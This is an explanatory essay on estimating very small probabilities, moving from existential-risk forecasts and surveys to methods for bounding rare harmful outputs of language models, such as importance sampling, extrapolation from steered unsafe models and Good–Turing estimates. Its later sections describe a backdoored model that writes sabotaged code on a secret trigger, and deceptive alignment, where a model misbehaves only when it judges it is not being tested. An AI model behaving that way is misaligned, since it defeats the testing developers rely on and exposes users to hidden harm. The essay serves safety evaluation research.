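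Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject both this and inflating forecasts for policymakers who ignore any risk below 1%. They think researchers should teach those policymakers about small risks instead. This seems right, because someone who decides to treat a 0.1% risk as seriously as a 1% risk can do so openly, whereas an inflated forecast hides that decision from everyone who uses it.

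Superforecasters have not proved themselves on rare events either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments that established superforecasters' reputation used questions to which experts had assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%. They expect the benefit of superforecasters' methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, although nobody knows how quickly. Critics of the programme argue that it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about extreme events.

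Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill extends below 10%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) analysed forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. Its co-author Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision "when describing very small probabilities". His example was distinguishing 5% from 2%, which involves much larger probabilities than distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 30 million.

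As with the collider estimates, survival is the only outcome anyone can record, so the lowest forecasts of extinction score best whether or not the risk was real.

### Minimums on platforms and in markets

Some forecasting platforms set an explicit floor. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, accepts answers from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. This limits the log loss on any question to 6.9 nats. But a user who believes an event has a 1 in 30 million chance has to overstate that chance by a factor of 30,000. On Kalshi, where contracts start at one cent, the factor is 300,000.

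Prices in prediction markets can stay well above that minimum, because sellers tie up nearly a dollar to earn a few cents. If a savings account pays 4%, selling a one-year contract on an impossible event for less than about 3.8 cents earns less than the account would, unless the exchange pays interest on the money set aside. Fees raise this threshold. The longer the contract runs, the more interest a seller gives up, so prices are especially unreliable for unlikely events in the distant future.

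A prediction market on human extinction would fail because a buyer who turned out to be right could not collect the payout. The contract would therefore be worthless to its holder, however high the risk.

### Surveys of researchers and audiences

In a 2023 survey that is still often cited, AI researchers could enter any number for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

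The answer format can change a median like this far more than the mean. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer 1% and the other 40 answer 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 16.6%. If a new format leads the 60 to answer 1 in 30 million instead, the median falls to 1 in 30 million, but the mean falls only to 16.0%. For anyone who acts on the mean, whether the high answers are sound therefore matters more than exactly how low the lowest ones are.

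Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the same question for the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. They replaced the free answer with seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%", described as "very unlikely or impossible". They counted each range as its midpoint, so someone who thought extinction impossible counted as 2.5%. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

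The floor had little effect on these results, since it can raise the mean by at most 2.5 percentage points and does not affect a median of 50%. Other features of the survey matter more. The audience had chosen to attend a talk by Soares based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question also included an assumption absent from the researchers' survey, that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares acknowledge both points, and add that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

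Superforecasters' answers have stayed low. In a 2025 METR survey, their median probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 0.15%, although METR asked only for intuitive impressions, not detailed forecasts.

### Inflated fears or misplaced confidence

The public survey is the best evidence that the answer scale inflates estimates of extinction risk. The tournament's experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been more open to unusual arguments.

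Yet the superforecasters, answering in percentages, gave medians of only 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction through engineered pathogens. Their 0.38% for AI was therefore probably not just the smallest number that came to mind. An awkward scale might lead someone who means "almost impossible" to write 1% or 2%, but it can't easily explain answers of 20% or more, since there are plenty of lower numbers to choose from.

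The main reason to distrust the low estimates is that the same forecasters misjudged AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had them by mid-2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
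| Result on MMLU, a broad exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, this combination would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But fast progress in AI makes all four more likely, so the fair ratio is probably much smaller, though it still favours the experts.

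Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. A simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Habitually answering "almost certainly not" earns a good score on such questions but a very bad one when the event does happen.

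Someone can also underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right about extinction. Karger described a later project in which 22 people with opposing views each spent some 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group put AI risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But they gave similar probabilities, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by then. They were also close on the risk over the next 1,000 years of a broader set of disasters, which included the death of half of humanity along with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group put that risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

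Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI will become dangerous. Unexpectedly fast progress counts against the sceptics on that point, though not decisively. The participants expected the most informative question resolving by 2030 to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point.

The public's medians deserve the least weight, because the same people gave answers that differed by a factor of 600,000 between the two formats. An expert median of 3% or 5% could be partly due to the scale, and the institute could measure the effect by asking the same experts in both formats. The superforecasters' 0.38% is in doubt less because of the format than because of their judgement of AI, since they gave a 2.3% chance to a mathematical result that arrived within three years.

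## Rare failures of language models: estimating what tests have not shown

Developers can run a language model a million times before release. If none of the outputs is harmful, they have to estimate the probability of a harmful output without any examples to count, just as forecasters of human extinction do.

Suppose each query has the same independent chance p of producing a harmful output. The chance that n queries produce none is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is 3.0. So with 95% confidence,

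p ≤ 3/n.

If a model produces no harmful outputs in n test queries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million clean queries, the bound is three in a million, since any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Laplace's rule estimates the rate as (0+1)/(n+2), or about one in a million. If the public then sends the model a billion queries a day, the bound allows up to about 3,000 harmful outputs a day and Laplace's estimate implies about 1,000, though the true number may be zero.

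Laplace's figure depends heavily on its uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to the model never failing. Suppose the developers instead give that possibility a prior probability of 50% and spread the other 50% uniformly over all failure rates. After a million clean queries, the estimated rate is about one in a trillion, or one harmful output in almost three years. Laplace's estimate from the same test is a million times higher, entirely because of the different prior.

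The rule of three needs no prior, but lowering its bound takes a lot of testing. To lower the bound to one harmful output a day, the developers would need three billion test queries without a harmful output, as many queries as the public sends in three days.

### When real use differs from the test

Both figures depend on the test queries being a random sample of the real ones. Suppose 1 in 10 million test queries uses a trick that makes the model produce harmful text 10% of the time. The failure rate in the test is then 1 in 100 million, and a test of a million queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures. If the trick spreads online after release and 1 in 1,000 queries uses it, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 harmful outputs a day, more than 30 times the upper bound.

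Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often models give harmful answers to particular questions. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. They then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. The worst rewording raised the chance to 19%.

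The result also depends on the accuracy of the judge. A million outputs are too many for people to read, so developers often use another language model to judge them. If that model detects only half of the harmful outputs, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, the test sets no bound on how often that kind occurs.

### Low probability estimation

Plain sampling cannot distinguish very small failure rates from one another. A sample of a million will almost certainly contain no failures whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024) call estimating such rates "low probability estimation" in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

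They chose a problem small enough to check the answers. Their models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, but have only one, two or four layers. Each model outputs the token with the highest score, so all the randomness is in the input. The inputs come from eight artificial sources that draw each token independently. Examples of these inputs are hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and random Spanish words.

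For each source and model, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often the model produced each token. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate each token's frequency. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually miss a given target token.

Wu and Hilton use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target common and then reweights the results. Suppose the model outputs the target only if the last two input tokens are two particular words, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in its place. The true rate is one in 100 million. If the sampler puts each word in its place half the time, a quarter of its inputs produce the target. Each of these gets a weight of (0.0001/0.5)², or 4 in 100 million, and the rest count as zero,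 so the expected average is one in 100 million, which matches the true rate. About 300 runs give a typical error of 10%.

The hard part is finding which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton use the gradient, which indicates roughly how much the target's score would rise if a given token were in a given position. Their first method draws a batch of inputs, averages their gradients, makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position and repeats this 256 times. It treats positions separately, so it can miss combinations, such as two tokens that matter only when they match. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a new token for one position, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs with a high target score.

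Activation extrapolation, the other approach, uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the last step computes the scores. It does not need an input that produces the target. In the main version, called quadratic logit decomposition, Wu and Hilton record the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs. They split each record into a component along one important direction and a remainder, chosen so that the two parts are uncorrelated. Treating the parts as independent, they combine every component with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic records. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

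For example, suppose the target requires both an unusual component and an unusual remainder, each of which occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs. The 65,536 records should contain six or seven of each, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every component with every remainder gives 4.3 billion synthetic records, of which about 43 have both, so the estimated rate is one in 100 million. If unusual components tend to occur with unusual remainders, the true rate is higher.

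A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

### Scoring the estimates

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so the same proportional error has the same loss at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Since many of the methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton replace each estimate x with axᶜ + b and fit the three constants to the data for each method and source. The constant b is in effect a probability floor set from the data, as in the adjusted rain forecasts. The table gives average losses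 after this adjustment.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it was still not very accurate. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if its estimates were always 11 times too high or always 3.8 times too low. Quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of source and model. More data would not fix it, because it levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. This suggests that the two parts of the decomposition are not really independent. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced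 sampling methods might have done better.

Wu and Hilton still prefer activation extrapolation as a research direction, because importance sampling does not work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular number is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that number's probability by treating the function as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

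With a good estimate, developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate that doesn't require finding such inputs might also reduce failures that a search would miss.

The experiments differ greatly from real failures. Developers could block a single token they feared, but a dangerous plan or a piece of malicious code takes many tokens. Real queries also do not consist of independently drawn words.

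### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that has produced only safe answers may still have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study of large commercial models, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They forecast how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set than the one tested.

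Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among n, the theory suggests that −ln p often shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

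A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate the probability, even if nobody would ever see the model write that sentence. However, the measurement misses every other way of giving the same instructions.

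The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

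A smaller experiment used whole sampled answers and checked them for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the riskiest query would have a probability above 50%.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer extrapolation would have cost too much. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion a day would mean a factor of a million.

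### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues estimate the rate for one query at a time. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Questions with a harmful most-likely answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
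|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use importance sampling with a less safe version of the same model. To create it, they calculate the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes. The altered model often gives harmful answers. The researchers weight each of those answers by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

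They also mix some of the original model back in at each token, using the same mixture formula as before. With a mixing weight of 10%, every token keeps at least a tenth of its probability under the original model, so every answer that the original could give stays possible. But this floor does not guarantee accuracy. A token's weight can be as high as 10, so an answer of 100 tokens could in principle have a weight of 10¹⁰⁰. A second adjustment lowers this maximum by switching to the original model after the first few tokens, so that only the tokens before the switch affect the weight.

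With 1,000 samples per question, the method's results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all the tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could not check it on much rarer failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time. They excluded from the comparison any question for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. Estimates as small as the 5 × 10⁻¹² they report for one question are therefore unconfirmed.

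Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving in their 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, where a rollout is one complete answer. They start from Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. At each token, they blend the two models' scores with a weight α on the original, so α = 0 gives the unsafe version and α = 1 gives the original.

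Once the rate of harmful answers is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose the rate is 32% at α = 0.6, 10% at 0.65, 3.2% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.75. Extending the line to α = 1, the original model, gives a rate of about 3 in 100,000. Measuring the four points takes a few hundred rollouts, whereas a tester would need about 30,000 rollouts of the original model to expect one harmful answer.

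Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on prompts to which the original model gave no harmful answer in 100 rollouts, measuring how well each method could pick out those with at least one in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. That figure measures how well the method ranks prompts by risk, which it could do even if all its estimates were ten times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they used drew directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues had tuned.

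If fewer than two of the blends give any harmful answers, the method cannot fit a line and returns a fixed floor of one in a million, which does not depend on the prompt. Pernice and Aranguri needed this floor for fewer than 1 prompt in 100.

Both methods require access to the model's internals or to a less safe version of the model, which developers usually have and outsiders often do not. The straight line is also not guaranteed to continue. It could break if the two models produce the same failure in different ways.

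### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Developers may also want to know how likely the next test is to show a new kind of failure. This probability is the missing mass, with kinds of failure in place of word pairs. Its Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, introduced this idea to software testing, specifically to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another a huge number of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash. The inputs followed about 5,000 different paths through the code, 447 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is therefore about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Böhme uses this as an upper bound on the chance of a crash, because a first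 crash would count as a new kind of behaviour.

If testers can recognise the failure, the rule of three gives a much smaller upper bound from the same run, about 5 in 100 million. But the Good–Turing figure covers everything new, including failures that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent draws from an unchanging source. Many fuzzers violate this by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further, so the chance of finding an error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates of residual risk are substantially too low for such fuzzers. A tester who relies on them might stop even though reaching the intended level of safety would take orders of magnitude more testing. People who try to break language models also build on their partial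 successes, so estimates based on their tests should have the same problem.

The simple count also goes wrong if one test can show many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th test enters a rarely used section and runs about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The Good–Turing formula then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain anything seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. On real programs, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. A single strange conversation with a chatbot can likewise contain several new kinds of failure.

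*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents. Its main experiments sort failures in records of agents' work into 538 categories and bound the chance that the next session contains a failure from a category not yet seen. The bound is meant to hold at every point during testing, so testers can stop at any time, and it is tighter than two bounds based on Good–Turing. But the experiments use language models as judges and a fixed list of categories, so an "unseen" failure is one that is on the list but has not occurred yet, which is easier to deal with than one nobody has thought of.

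Another approach compares independent searches. Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws in a system and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 flaws. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that researchers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is. It also warns that the method breaks down when the searches are not independent. If both auditors look in the same obvious places and 14 flaws overlap, the estimated total is 21.4. They have found 21, so the audit looks nearly complete even if many flaws lie elsewhere.

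### A trigger that no test contains

Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that it writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a particular 20-letter string. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings. If no test includes the right one, the tampered model gives the same results as a safe one, so the rule of three, Laplace's rule and Good–Turing give the same figures for both. Sampling from a less safe version does not solve the problem either. It may correctly show that the model almost never writes sabotaged code in response to the tested prompts, but none of those prompts contains the string.

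A model might also look for signs that it is being tested and misbehave only when it finds none. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that low probability estimation could still detect it, because even a very capable model should occasionally mistake a test for real use. If the model did so and acted catastrophically once in a trillion tests, no feasible number of tests would reveal it. But catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would hardly ever take one by accident. If the harmless model's rate were, say, 10⁻⁴⁰, even an estimate wrong by a factor of a billion could tell the two models apart.

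ARC proposes getting such an estimate without an example by looking for internal features that would all have to be active together for a catastrophe to occur. If there are 20 such features, each active on 1% of inputs independently of the others, the chance that all are active is 0.01²⁰, the 10⁻⁴⁰ above.

A theoretical objection to this plan is that estimating such probabilities accurately for every possible model is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in all cases unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. ARC accepts this but says the estimates need only be "competitive with the AI system", meaning they should use whatever information the model or its training process had.

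ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. The puzzle has 100 conditions, and a random input meets each with a probability of 7/8. The exact share of inputs that solve it may be impossible to calculate. But if the puzzle was chosen at random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, is a reasonable estimate, because it is the average over all puzzles of that kind. If training instead selected a puzzle that unusually many inputs solve, this estimate would be far too low, but the training process would then contain information about the selection. ARC hopes to build an estimate alongside the model during training, so that the estimate reflects this information.

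This reply shows that the theoretical barrier does not necessarily make ARC's goal impossible, but ARC does not yet have a method that achieves it. ARC reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments, and it considers its simplest approach, which models a network one layer at a time, fundamentally flawed. For example, one layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next might calculate it again and check that the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that no longer has information about how the first answer was calculated would estimate the chance of agreement at 50%.

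The 20-letter trigger also remains difficult. ARC suggests estimating the failure rate over a very broad range of inputs, so that the trigger has some chance of being included. That chance may be too small to noticeably change the estimate, and a model could fail only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The estimate would then have to use what the model has learned about the inputs it is likely to encounter.

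### Using a floor in a risk assessment

A probability floor stops people from reading "none observed" as "none possible". A company that sets the probability of harmful outputs to zero after a clean test has no reason to pay for monitoring. With a floor of one in a million, a company whose model produces a billion outputs a day has to plan for 1,000 harmful ones, and can compare the cost of a filter with the damage they would do.

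The floor that Laplace's estimate sets after a test with no failures depends only on the number of queries, not on anything about the model. Ten million clean queries instead of one million lower it tenfold, whether the model is safe or has a hidden trigger. The floor therefore cannot help a company choose between two models that have both passed the same test.

A fixed probability floor gives absurd estimates for the worst harms, as it does for experiments that might destroy the Earth. If each output had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic, a billion outputs a day would lead to about 1,000 pandemics a day. Anyone assessing that risk has to ask what the model could contribute to a pandemic and what else would have to go wrong.
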